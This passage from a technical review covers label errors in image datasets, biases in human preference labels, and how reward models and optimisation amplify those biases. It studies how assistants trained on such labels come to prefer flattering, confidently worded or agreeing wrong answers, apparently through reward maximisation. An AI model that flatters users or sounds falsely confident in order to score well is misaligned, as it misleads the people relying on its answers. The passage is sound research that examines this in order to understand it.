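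Most real patterns are less consistent than this. Suppose the thresholds are still 0.8 for "wolf" and 0.7 for "husky", and the model recognises huskies in snow as a group and learns how often they carry each label. If at most 30% of them are labelled "wolf", the model gives them a husky probability of at least 0.7, and the method flags the wrong labels. If the share is between 30% and 80%, these photographs reach neither threshold, so the method leaves them out of its count.

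If 95 of 100 photographs of huskies in snow are labelled "wolf", the model gives all 100 a wolf probability of 0.95. Confident learning then accepts the 95 wrong labels and flags the five correct "husky" labels. Removing those five photographs leaves the next model with only wrong labels for huskies in snow.

Confident learning finds an error only where the model's prediction differs from the label. It can find even very frequent confusion between two classes if the model can't predict which examples are mislabelled. It can also find a pattern of errors that the model has only partly learned. It misses errors when annotators mislabel a recognisable kind of input most of the time.

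### Tests with planted and natural errors

Northcutt and colleagues first tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed a fixed share of the training labels at random, with different probabilities for different pairs of classes, and measured a network's accuracy on unchanged test labels. With 20% of the training labels wrong, removing the flagged photographs before training raised accuracy from 78% to 91%. With 40% wrong, it raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. With 70% wrong, accuracy was poor whether or not the flagged photographs were removed.

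In the 20% condition, the standard version of confident learning found 86% of the wrong labels when they were spread over all classes, but a third of the labels it flagged were correct. The planted errors were class-conditional, so the experiment shows how well the method works when its main assumption holds.

A second test used Amazon customer reviews, with the number of stars as the label. Fewer than 4% of these labels were estimated to be wrong, too few for a useful test, so the training set combined 244,000 reviews that confident learning methods had flagged with about 766,000 others. Removing the suspected errors raised accuracy from 84.4% to 90.2% after long training. The test favoured confident learning, because the training set contained unusually many of the errors that the method can find.

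The reviews also show how a model's limits can produce false alarms. One reviewer gave a single star and wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b," but the method suggested five stars. The model used an average of word features and handled sarcasm badly, so the correct labels of sarcastic reviews looked like mistakes.

The third dataset was ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers use to compare image classifiers. The largest confusion in its training set was between "projectile" and "missile": the method classified 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles. After scaling, this came to 0.05% of the dataset. Because the categories are roughly equal in size, about half of the images labelled "projectile" would be missiles by this estimate. The method also classified 433 images labelled "missile" as other projectiles, and it found similar confusions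 between "tub" and "bathtub" and between "green lizard" and "chameleon".

These counts are the algorithm's estimates, and nobody checked all the images. The researchers inspected 500 images that a related version of the method had flagged, and found a problem with 58% of them. The problems included overlapping categories, images showing several objects, and plain errors. A missile is a projectile, so many of the 645 labels are true but less specific than the collection requires.

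### Errors in ten benchmark test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller applied confident learning to ten widely used datasets. They showed the examples it flagged to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Five workers judged each example, choosing the recorded label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. The team counted an example as an error if fewer than three workers supported the recorded label.

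| Dataset | Contents | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
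| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

The average error rate was 3.3%. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, the workers saw only a sample of the flagged examples, and the team extrapolated from it. These two datasets and Caltech-256 had no separate test set, so the team examined each one in full.

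The workers reviewed only examples that the method had flagged, so the rates are lower bounds. To find out how much the method had missed, Northcutt and colleagues had experts review 1,934 ImageNet images, with at most one flagged and one unflagged image from each category. The experts spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with five seconds for the workers. They judged the label wrong for 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the others. The method had flagged only 11% of all the images, so the team concluded that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, rather than 6%.

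By the same arithmetic, roughly three quarters of all the errors were in images that the method had passed as correct. Many of these images showed both the labelled object and another one, so whether the label is wrong depends on how an error is defined. But if only errors with a single clear correction count, the method still missed about 60% of them.

The review didn't establish how many of the missed errors were systematic. Many probably were, because the model that checked the test images had been trained on ImageNet's training labels, which ImageNet's creators had collected in the same way as the test labels. The model's predictions were therefore unlikely to contradict an error that was common in both sets.

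The workers saw the model's suggestion, so their confirmation was not fully independent of the model either. For one image labeled "tick", the model suggested "scorpion" and the workers accepted it. The animal was a camel spider, which is also called a wind scorpion but isn't a scorpion.

### How ImageNet's labelling procedure produced errors

ImageNet's creators took their category names from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered the words into image search engines. According to Northcutt and colleagues, they then asked Mechanical Turk workers whether each image contained an object from the category searched for. The workers were to accept an image even if the object was partly hidden or other objects were visible. They judged one label at a time rather than choosing the best of the 1,000 categories.

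This procedure can produce wrong labels even when every worker follows the instructions. If a search for "projectile" finds a photograph of a missile, a worker who is asked whether it contains a projectile should answer yes. A photograph of several objects receives the label of whichever search found it, even if another object is more prominent. For 597 of the 2,916 confirmed errors in the test images, most workers saw both the recorded and the suggested category.

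Some category names were also ambiguous. "Corn" and "ear" are separate categories, and the collection has two categories called "crane" and two called "maillot", a kind of swimsuit. A worker who saw only the name would have had trouble telling such categories apart.

The procedure may also explain why confident learning could find the missiles. A photograph of a missile was labeled "missile" or "projectile" depending partly on which search had returned it. The model is given the photograph but not the search term, so it can't fully predict the label, and the errors are close to random within the class. If the search term is correlated with something visible in the image, the model can learn the error. For example, if searches for "projectile" mostly returned diagrams and searches for "missile" mostly returned photographs, a model would learn to label diagrams of missiles as projectiles.

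### Larger models and recorded errors

Northcutt and colleagues also asked whether the errors had led researchers to prefer the wrong models. They compared 34 image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet. The overall ranking stayed largely the same when they corrected or removed the known errors in the test set.

On the 1,428 test images for which most workers had agreed on a different label, the models that matched the recorded labels best tended to match the corrected labels worst. NASNet-large, a large network that can represent complicated patterns, fell from first place to 29th. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last place to first.

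| Model | Matched the recorded, wrong label | Matched the corrected label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50, PyTorch version | 13.5% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50, Keras version | 14.9% | 66.8% |
| NASNet-large | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| SqueezeNet 1.0 | 9.7% | 63.7% |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% |

None of the models had trained on these images. A model that chose at random among the 999 wrong categories would match the incorrect label 0.1% of the time, while NASNet-large matched it almost 20% of the time. The models must therefore have learned something about which errors annotators make, although an incorrect label would also be easier to guess if it described a second object in the image.

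The errors would change the choice of model if they were more common. The 1,428 images were about 2.9% of the test images with a clear label. The team removed correctly labelled images to simulate test sets with more errors, and found that ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once errors reached about 9% of the test set. A similar reversal occurred among 13 models on CIFAR-10, but that comparison is based on only 18 images.

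The paper's intuitive explanation is that larger models fit every statistical pattern in the data more closely, including patterns in the errors. Developers may also have chosen newer designs because they scored well on a test set that counts such errors as correct. Or large models may be more sensitive to the change in the data caused by correcting the labels. The paper's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

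Capacity doesn't account for all the differences. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same basic architecture but differ by seven percentage points on the corrected labels. SqueezeNet is very small and repeated few of the recorded errors, but it also gave few of the corrected answers. The choice of images may also matter. The checking model had suggested each corrected label, so models that resemble it have an advantage on this subset. The finding is also limited to image classifiers trained on human labels. In some weak-to-strong experiments, larger students copy fewer of the supervisor's errors.

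### Several models voting on each label

Confident learning usually relies on one model. Brodley and Friedl had earlier used several, assuming that label errors don't depend on the model. If so, a decision tree and a method that copies the label of the most similar example should both predict a label different from the wrong one. They trained three such classifiers on three quarters of the data, used them to check the labels in the remaining quarter, and repeated this for each quarter.

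A *majority filter* discards an example if more than half of the classifiers contradict its label. A *consensus filter* discards it only if all of them do. Suppose each of three classifiers fails to notice a wrong label with probability *e*, independently of the others. The probability that a wrong label survives is then

majority: 3*e*²(1 − *e*) + *e*³

consensus: 1 − (1 − *e*)³.

If *e* is 20%, 10% of wrong labels survive the majority filter and 49% survive the consensus filter. The consensus filter keeps more of the correct labels. If each classifier wrongly contradicts 20% of them, the majority filter discards 10% and the consensus filter only 0.8%.

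Brodley and Friedl tested the filters on five datasets after randomly swapping labels between classes that experts considered easy to confuse. One dataset was for classifying land cover from satellite measurements. With 14% of its training labels wrong, the majority filter missed 18% of the planted errors and discarded 20% of the other examples. The consensus filter missed 42% and discarded 7%. Both filters still raised the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy, from 76.5% to 85.0% with the majority filter and to 82.8% with the consensus filter.

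The classifiers' mistakes were not independent even in this test. The nearest-neighbour classifier alone would have discarded 24% of the examples with unchanged labels. Three independent classifiers, each as accurate as this one, would all contradict the same correct label only 1.4% of the time, compared with the observed 7%. Some of these examples may have been mislabelled in the original data, and the other two classifiers may have been less accurate, but neither seems likely to explain a fivefold difference on its own.

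The errors already in the land-cover data were probably harder to find than the ones Brodley and Friedl added by swapping labels. The labels came from three maps that agreed on only about 20% of the Earth's land surface. Mapmakers often recorded the vegetation that would grow in a place naturally, even where people had changed it. If they marked most of the farmland in a region as forest for this reason, all three classifiers could learn the same error, and neither filter would flag it. Brodley and Friedl measured only how well the filters found the swapped labels.

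Voting can also remove correct labels from whole classes. In one test, classifiers used weather measurements to predict the severity of Australian bush fires each day, on a scale from 1 (no fire) to 8. Before the researchers added any errors, the majority filter kept about 2,100 of the 2,481 days without a fire but only 49 of the 972 days with one. The researchers suspected that the weather measurements couldn't distinguish the levels of severity, or that the labels were too subjective. In either case, the classifiers' agreement showed that they couldn't predict the labels, not that the labels were wrong.

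### Comparing detection methods

In *AQuA*, Goswami, Sanil and colleagues (2023) compared confident learning with three other methods on 17 datasets of images, text, tables and time series. They planted label errors at rates of up to 40%. Some errors were uniform, some depended on the class, and some on the input.

The other three methods use different signals. *Area Under the Margin* (AUM) tracks a model's scores during training and flags examples for which another class keeps scoring higher than the recorded label. CINCER uses a similar signal and refers suspicious examples to an expert. SimiFeat uses the labels of the examples with the most similar features, on the assumption that such examples share a true label.

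SimiFeat ranked best of the four methods at finding the planted errors, and confident learning ranked worst. Errors that depended on the input or on the class were harder to find than uniform ones. Results varied between datasets, and confident learning did slightly better than the other three on clothing photographs with uniform errors.

The ranking is hard to interpret because of how the benchmark scores the methods. The F1 score combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged, but the benchmark uses a weighted version that also gives credit for leaving correct labels unflagged. If this version is calculated in the usual way, a method that flags nothing averages 75.8 over error rates of 2%, 10% and 40%. With uniform errors, AUM scored between 75 and 76 on all but one of the reported datasets, so it may have flagged hardly anything.

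Confident learning scored only 45.6 on CIFAR-10 with uniform errors, far below a method that flags nothing, so it flagged many correct labels. The training results also suggest this, because with no planted errors, the later classifiers scored 74.3 on CIFAR-10 without cleaning and 46.0 after confident learning had removed the suspected errors.

The original experiments, by contrast, found a large improvement on CIFAR-10. Goswami and colleagues deliberately did little tuning, because users who don't know which labels are wrong can't tune a method well. Confident learning depends on good predicted probabilities, so with a poorly trained model it may flag many correct labels as errors. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of how the method performs with little tuning than of how well it can perform.

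None of the four methods solves the problem of a consistently mislabelled group. If annotators label nearly all huskies in snow as wolves, the most similar examples have the wrong label too, so SimiFeat finds no conflict. The recorded label also scores highest early in training, so AUM does not flag it, and nothing triggers CINCER to query the expert. Information from outside the labels could help, for example from a pretrained model that was not trained on them.

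People who check only the flagged labels usually can't detect this weakness. Goswami and colleagues point out that experts who see only flagged examples can measure how many flags are justified, but not how many errors the method missed. The ImageNet review was informative because it included images that confident learning had not flagged.

### How human errors differ from planted ones

Planted errors are convenient because the researcher knows where they are, but people make mistakes differently. Chen, Ye and colleagues concluded that real label noise is unlikely to be class-conditional, that is, to depend only on an example's true class. The ImageNet errors fit this conclusion, since a photograph that shows two objects is more likely to receive a disputed label than one of the same class that shows a single object.

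For more realistic tests, *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) had Mechanical Turk workers relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The resulting datasets, CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, contain real human mistakes. The paper also describes three ways researchers simulate errors that depend on the input: mislabeling examples near class boundaries more often, letting different parts of an image affect the probability of an error, and giving different groups within a class different error rates. The third is closest to the dialect errors in hate-speech data.

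*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* creates label errors by degrading images. It measures how much label probabilities vary between images of the same class, and finds variation in every setting. Under class-conditional noise, there would be none. It also compares its labels with CIFAR-10H, in which about 50 people labelled each test image. Mild degradation generally produces label distributions closer to the human ones.

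A benchmark that uses human disagreement as its reference can test whether a method copes with blurred or ambiguous images. But the errors that confident learning misses most reliably are ones on which annotators largely agree. If nearly all of 50 people make the same mistake about an image, their answers look like those for an easy image, and the benchmark will treat the wrong label as certain.

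## What human preference labels reward besides correctness

Wrong preference labels are harder to identify than wrong image labels. A photograph of a husky has a correct label even if every annotator gets it wrong, but raters can have good reasons for liking a response apart from its accuracy.

### Mistakes, tastes and disagreements

Suppose somebody asks an assistant whether they can eat cooked rice that stood on the counter overnight. One response confidently says yes, while the other says no and explains why. A rater who chooses the first has made a *mistake*, because they would choose differently if they knew that bacteria in the rice can make people ill. Suppose instead that both responses say no, one in two sentences and the other in three paragraphs. A rater may reasonably prefer either, and this preference is a *taste* because learning more about rice wouldn't change it. *Disagreement*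 between raters can come from different tastes or from a mistake that only some of them make.

A reward model learns the mistakes most raters make as readily as the tastes most of them share. Only the mistakes are systematic label errors, but shared tastes also cause trouble if users like different things than raters do. Disagreement among raters can do harm even when nobody is mistaken. If 60% of raters prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, an assistant trained to get the highest score will tend to write long answers for everybody.

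Disagreement between annotators is also a poor guide to which labels are wrong. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), which draws lessons from older machine translation research, warns that disagreement is more than noise. One reason is that a single ranking merges several qualities, so a response can win on fluency despite being less accurate. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) describes annotators with recurring habits, such as avoiding firm judgements when a text is unclear. Annotators whose habits differ will keep disagreeing however carefully they work. A mistake that all annotators make produces no disagreement, so checking for disagreement won't reveal it.

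Most preference datasets record which response the rater chose but not why. One of the most widely used is hh-rlhf, a public set of about 160,800 preference labels from the AI company Anthropic. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo judge the helpfulness and harmlessness of the responses in this dataset. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice on 86% of the pairs where a reward model had matched that choice both before and after training on the labels, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had contradicted it both times. Revel and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to ambiguous pairs. Some of the disputed choices are probably mistakes, but the two models may also share a preference that the raters didn't have.

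### Why raters go by what they can see

A rater can see a response's tone, length and polish at once, but may have to look up every claim to find out whether it is accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters therefore look for shortcuts. The team told the crowdworkers who checked responses for errors to use Wikipedia or Google, and paid them 60 pence per pair of responses. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two responses for a whole list of possible errors.

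The workers agreed most on whether a response had refused the request (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least on whether it contained a factual error (0.64). A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong date.

First impressions also affected judgements that should have been independent of them. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a response that a model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but should have been no less accurate than others. The workers nevertheless marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, apparently because they had already decided the responses were bad.

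Relying on visible cues can be sensible. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine language models multiple-choice questions and encouraged them to say how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers that expressed doubt. A rater who can't check anything will therefore do better by choosing the confident answer than by choosing at random.

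When raters judge answers by how confident they sound, their mistakes are concentrated in pairs where the wrong answer sounds more confident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rater compares a right answer with a wrong one, and the right one sounds more confident in 60% of pairs. The rater has time to check only a fifth of the pairs, chooses correctly on those, and picks the more confident answer on the rest. The labels are then 68% correct, which may seem acceptable for a difficult task. But where the wrong answer sounds more confident, 80% of the labels are wrong, and all the mistakes are in these pairs. A model trained on such labels can learn to prefer the confident answer every time.

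Paying annotators to be careful may not help much. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels that an AI system had suggested. They showed a weak tendency to save effort by reporting fewer errors, and extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The annotators' attitudes towards AI affected their answers, even though the task had objectively right ones.

### Confident answers

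Hosking and colleagues first measured how much different kinds of error mattered to people. One group of workers checked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error, and another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the request did.

This result could mean that the people giving scores noticed the factual errors and forgave them, which would be a matter of taste, or that they missed them, which would be a mistake. A second experiment supports the latter explanation. The researchers had models answer the same kinds of request in different styles, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive, using instructions that the workers couldn't see. Workers then marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked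 a subset of the responses themselves.

| Style of response | Factual errors according to workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The figures are shares of responses, excluding refusals. The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. This label error is systematic because the share of errors that workers miss depends on tone, which a student can easily recognise.

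The researchers who checked the responses knew what they were testing. Their 300 responses covered five styles, so each percentage in the right-hand column is based on about 60 responses or fewer, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three responses. The evidence that workers miss more errors when a response sounds assertive is much stronger than the evidence that assertive responses contain more errors. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

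Difficult language didn't mislead the workers in the same way. They reported factual errors in 5.1% of responses written in simple words and 4.4% of those written in technical ones, which wasn't a significant difference. But assertive language and difficult language both affected how repetitive a response seemed. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive responses, while the workers reported it in 1.2%.

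Assertive responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between the two ratings. Hosking and colleagues note that the cause could run in either direction, since a good response may seem more assertive. But responses written to sound cautious received the worst ratings, which suggests that tone itself has some effect. Instructions to sound cautious also made the models refuse much more often, so the refusals may explain part of the low ratings.

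Zhou and colleagues separated tone from content more completely. They showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I think it's". The participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on nearly 90% of the answers that expressed certainty and nearly 90% of those with plain openings such as "The answer is", but looked up about 90% of those that expressed doubt. Apparently, people will trust an answer that doesn't sound especially confident as long as it doesn't express doubt.

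These participants decided whether to trust one answer, which is a different task from choosing between two. But Zhou and colleagues also examined datasets of preference labels and found a bias against expressions of uncertainty. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reported that people trusted language models too much in several languages. In that study, individual annotators matched, 79% to 93% of the time, the agreed label for how certain a response sounded, so people can recognise a confident tone fairly consistently.

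If two responses both name a country's capital correctly, a rater who dislikes hedging may reasonably prefer the one that doesn't begin with an apology. The dislike becomes a mistake when it leads the rater to pick a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one, or the more misleading of two wrong answers.

### Longer answers

Length is harder to judge, because a longer answer often contains more useful information. Hosking and colleagues found that people scored longer responses higher until the text began to repeat itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews the research on length, cites an estimate that length is a dominant style factor in large-scale crowdsourced voting on language models. Correcting for it substantially changes how the models rank. The same review calls the length bias in preference data slight, although training can amplify it.

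A rater who votes for the longer response could be influenced by its content, a taste for detail or the mistaken impression that a long answer must be thorough. Correcting for length removes all three effects, including the preference for answers that are longer because the question needed it. A better test would compare responses that contain the same information in different numbers of words.

The preference also depends on the rater. In tests for *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human choices between long-form answers, GPT-4o and the human rater chose different answers in 419 cases. In 248 of these (59%), GPT-4o chose the longer answer. A team that replaces its human raters with a model may therefore get labels that favour longer answers more strongly.

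### What predicts a rater's choice

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether raters reward agreement with the user, which, unlike tone or length, depends on what the user has said. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf and had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features. These included which response was more truthful, better written, more authoritative or friendlier, and which better matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences.

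They then fitted a Bayesian logistic regression, which predicts the rater's choice from the features:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ *αᵢφᵢ*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *φᵢ* is +1 if response A has more of feature *i*, −1 if response B has more, and 0 if they are equal. The weight *αᵢ* measures how much the feature matters. The method starts by assuming that each weight is probably close to zero and equally likely to be negative or positive, then adjusts it using the data.

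The regression predicted the human choice on 71.3% of held-out pairs. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, reached about 72%. The features therefore capture most of what a much larger model could learn about the raters' choices. No single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but the effects add up. A feature that raises the probability from 50% to 56% has a weight of about 0.24, and five such features favouring the same response raise it to 77%.

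Raters tended to choose responses that were more truthful, other things being equal, and responses that better matched the user's views. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis with different parts of the data left out and with individual features removed. Matching the user's views was always among the strongest predictors of raters' choices, though authoritativeness was sometimes stronger.

The study doesn't establish that raters like flattery. GPT-4 judged which response was more truthful and could have been wrong, although the results were similar when Claude 2 assessed the features. A bigger problem is that the feature for matching the user covers preferences as well as beliefs. If a user says they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe, a recipe without meat matches the user better, and the rater is right to choose it. The regression also doesn't record whether the user's beliefs were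 true.

### A test with 266 misconceptions

For a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions. About half came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, and a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, which one of the researchers checked. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by asking Claude 2 how likely each was to be true. The easiest level included the claim that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest included the claims that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States and that the sun looks yellow from space.

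In each trial, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. Five crowdworkers then chose between a response that corrected the user and explained why, and a sycophantic one that argued convincingly for the misconception. They couldn't use the internet or check facts any other way. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably when the misconception was harder.

This pattern is expected if people choose the truth when they know it and otherwise go by how convincing a response sounds. The raters were not the users who held the misconceptions, so they had nothing to gain from flattery, and their wrong choices were probably mistakes rather than a preference for being agreed with. For the same reason, the researchers expected the raters to be more reliable than users judging replies to their own claims.

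In other respects, the test was harder than ordinary rating. The team had a model write 4,096 sycophantic responses to each misconception and used a reward model to pick the best. Everyday responses are rarely so persuasive, and the paper describes this selection step only for the sycophantic responses. The difficulty levels also reflect what Claude 2 found plausible, which may differ from what people find plausible, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of the misconceptions may be true.

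Adding raters helps only with misconceptions that most raters recognise. A majority vote is wrong more often than a single rater when most raters miss the misconception.

### When agreement is appropriate

Measuring sycophancy requires knowing whether the user was right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) added this information to three collections of preference labels: hh-rlhf; Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on responses from competing models; and Community Alignment, for which annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

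Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a language model, graded the 41,783 sampled conversations in which the user had made a claim. It classified each claim as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested or something else, and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The *agreeability gap* is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

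| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred response less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Agreeability gap | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap on contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
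| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

When two responses differed in agreeability, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment. This preference was often strongest where the user was right and a good response would agree. If raters simply liked flattery, they should prefer agreement in all three collections whether or not the user was right.

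Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often only one response in a pair agreed inappropriately. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response did so in 10.9% of pairs and only the rejected one in 8.8%, a gap of about 2 percentage points. The gap was 2.3 points in hh-rlhf and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Raters disliked the opposite fault, challenging a user who was right. In Chatbot Arena, only the preferred response did this in 2.2% of pairs and only the rejected one in 6.3%. Part of the general preference for agreeable responses is therefore a justified dislike of needless contradiction.

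The large exception is invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where the more agreeable response led by 23.4 points. For example, a user might describe treating a friend badly and ask for approval. Users cast the votes themselves, so they have a personal reason to prefer approval. But when users with invalid claims seemed open to correction, the gap was −3.5%, meaning they slightly preferred to hear that they were wrong.

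These figures depend on a model's judgement of both the claims and the responses. The grader matched the majority of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples. With two other models as graders, the overall gaps stayed positive in all three collections, but the graders often disagreed about which of two responses was more agreeable. Random grading errors of this kind would pull the measured gaps towards zero, so the true preference for agreement may be somewhat stronger. But unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, the gaps don't control for how well written or informative a response was.

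The two studies are compatible, because the earlier regression showed that matching the user's views helps a response win, and the newer analysis shows that much of this advantage arises where agreement is appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Myra Cheng and co-authors, who found more social sycophancy in preferred than in rejected responses in four datasets, though the differences were again small. The evidence shows only that some raters reward flattery on some subjects, and that many others fail to notice false claims they can't check.

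### Instructions and rater pools

The differences between the three collections may come from how people labeled them. For hh-rlhf, crowdworkers had to imagine they had written the request and choose the more helpful response. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for whichever response they like. Community Alignment recruited annotators in several countries to study differences in values, which may have made them think more carefully about what a response endorsed.

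The collections also contain different conversations, so comparing their overall gaps doesn't isolate the effect of the instructions. Factual claims appear in 92% of the graded hh-rlhf examples but 59% of those in Community Alignment, where users more often talk about themselves. Comparing claims of the same kind partly corrects for this. The contrast between +23.4% and −2.3% on invalid moral or interpersonal claims remains, though those claims may also differ between the collections.

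Language doesn't explain the small gap in Community Alignment, because the gap was only +0.7% among annotators working in English. But opposite tendencies may cancel out in the combined results of a broad pool of raters. Among annotators in the United States, the gap was +10.1% on invalid factual claims and −14.2% on contested claims that users made about themselves. The first figure comes from 375 comparisons based on only about 125 choices, so it could easily change with more data. Still, it suggests that people prefer agreement with a falsehood even when labels are collected this way.

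There is more direct evidence that instructions matter. Hosking and colleagues found that workers' overall scores were more closely related to the errors in a response when the workers had first checked it for specific errors. In the hate-speech study by Sap and colleagues, telling workers about a tweet's dialect changed how offensive they found it. A developer who asks only which response is better leaves raters to decide what counts, and one who asks them to check the facts first will probably get somewhat different labels. With either instruction, raters will still miss errors that they lack the knowledge or time to find.

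Even perfect raters could produce labels that teach a model to agree too much. Suppose users are right in 90% of the conversations where they make a claim, and raters always choose the response that is correct about it. Raters will then choose the agreeing response 90% of the time. A model that can tell true claims from false ones could learn to agree only with the true ones, but a model that can't will learn to agree with false claims too, because the agreeing response is usually the one chosen.

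## How reward models and assistants take up the bias in their labels

Most of the biases that researchers have measured in preference labels are small. Raters' preference for flattery may change the winner in only a few comparisons out of a hundred. But training an assistant to get high scores from a reward model can turn a slight preference among raters into something the assistant does regularly.

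### A bias term in the Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually train reward models with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that can also rank chess players from the results of their games. It gives each response a score *r* and assumes that response A beats response B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), with σ as in the regression on raters' choices.

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%.

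For each preference label, training reduces the loss −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). This is the log loss again, so with enough labels the predicted probability approaches the share of raters who chose A. Now suppose that raters respond to a response's quality *q* plus *b* times its flattery *f*. The reward model then fits their choices best when

*r* = *q* + *b*·*f* + *c*.

The constant *c* is the same for all responses to one request, so it cancels out of every comparison, but the flattery term remains. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of *b* more precise. A second reward model trained with a different random seed will learn about the same *b*, as long as it can detect flattery.

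Here is an example with *b* = 0.5, in which a correct answer without flattery competes with three versions of a wrong one.

| Response | Quality | Flattery | Score | How often the correct answer beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | – |
| Wrong answer, no flattery | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 67% |
| Wrong answer, some flattery | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Wrong answer, heavy flattery | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 43% |

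If raters see only the first three kinds of response, the correct answer wins most comparisons. Someone who checked the labels by majority vote would find nothing wrong with them. But the assistant may occasionally write the fourth kind, which scores higher than the correct answer.

Suppose 1% of the assistant's responses are wrong answers with heavy flattery, and the rest are correct answers that score 1.0. A user who receives one random response gets a flattering one 1% of the time. Best-of-N selects a flattering response whenever there is one among the N samples, which happens 28% of the time with 32 samples, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

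Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually add a penalty, with weight *β*, for moving far from the original model. In the best solution, each response's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(*r*/*β*), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Raters would prefer the flattering answer to the correct one by only 57% to 43%, but its share of responses rises from 1% to 17% with *β* = 0.1 and to 80% with *β* = 0.05.

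The example assumes that each extra unit of flattery adds the same amount to the score. Real raters may be repelled by heavy flattery, and a reward model that has never seen any has to extrapolate. A *b* of 0.5 is also high. In hh-rlhf, the largest single-feature effect that Sharma and colleagues found corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. At that weight, the wrong answer would need 2.9 units of flattery to match the correct one's score, compared with 1.4 in the example. Whether an assistant ever writes such a response depends on how varied its responses are and how hard the developers optimise.

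### Biases in finished reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several biases in five openly available reward models. Three are Skywork models trained by the same process from different language models. The fourth comes from the research institute AllenAI, and the fifth is an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of network.

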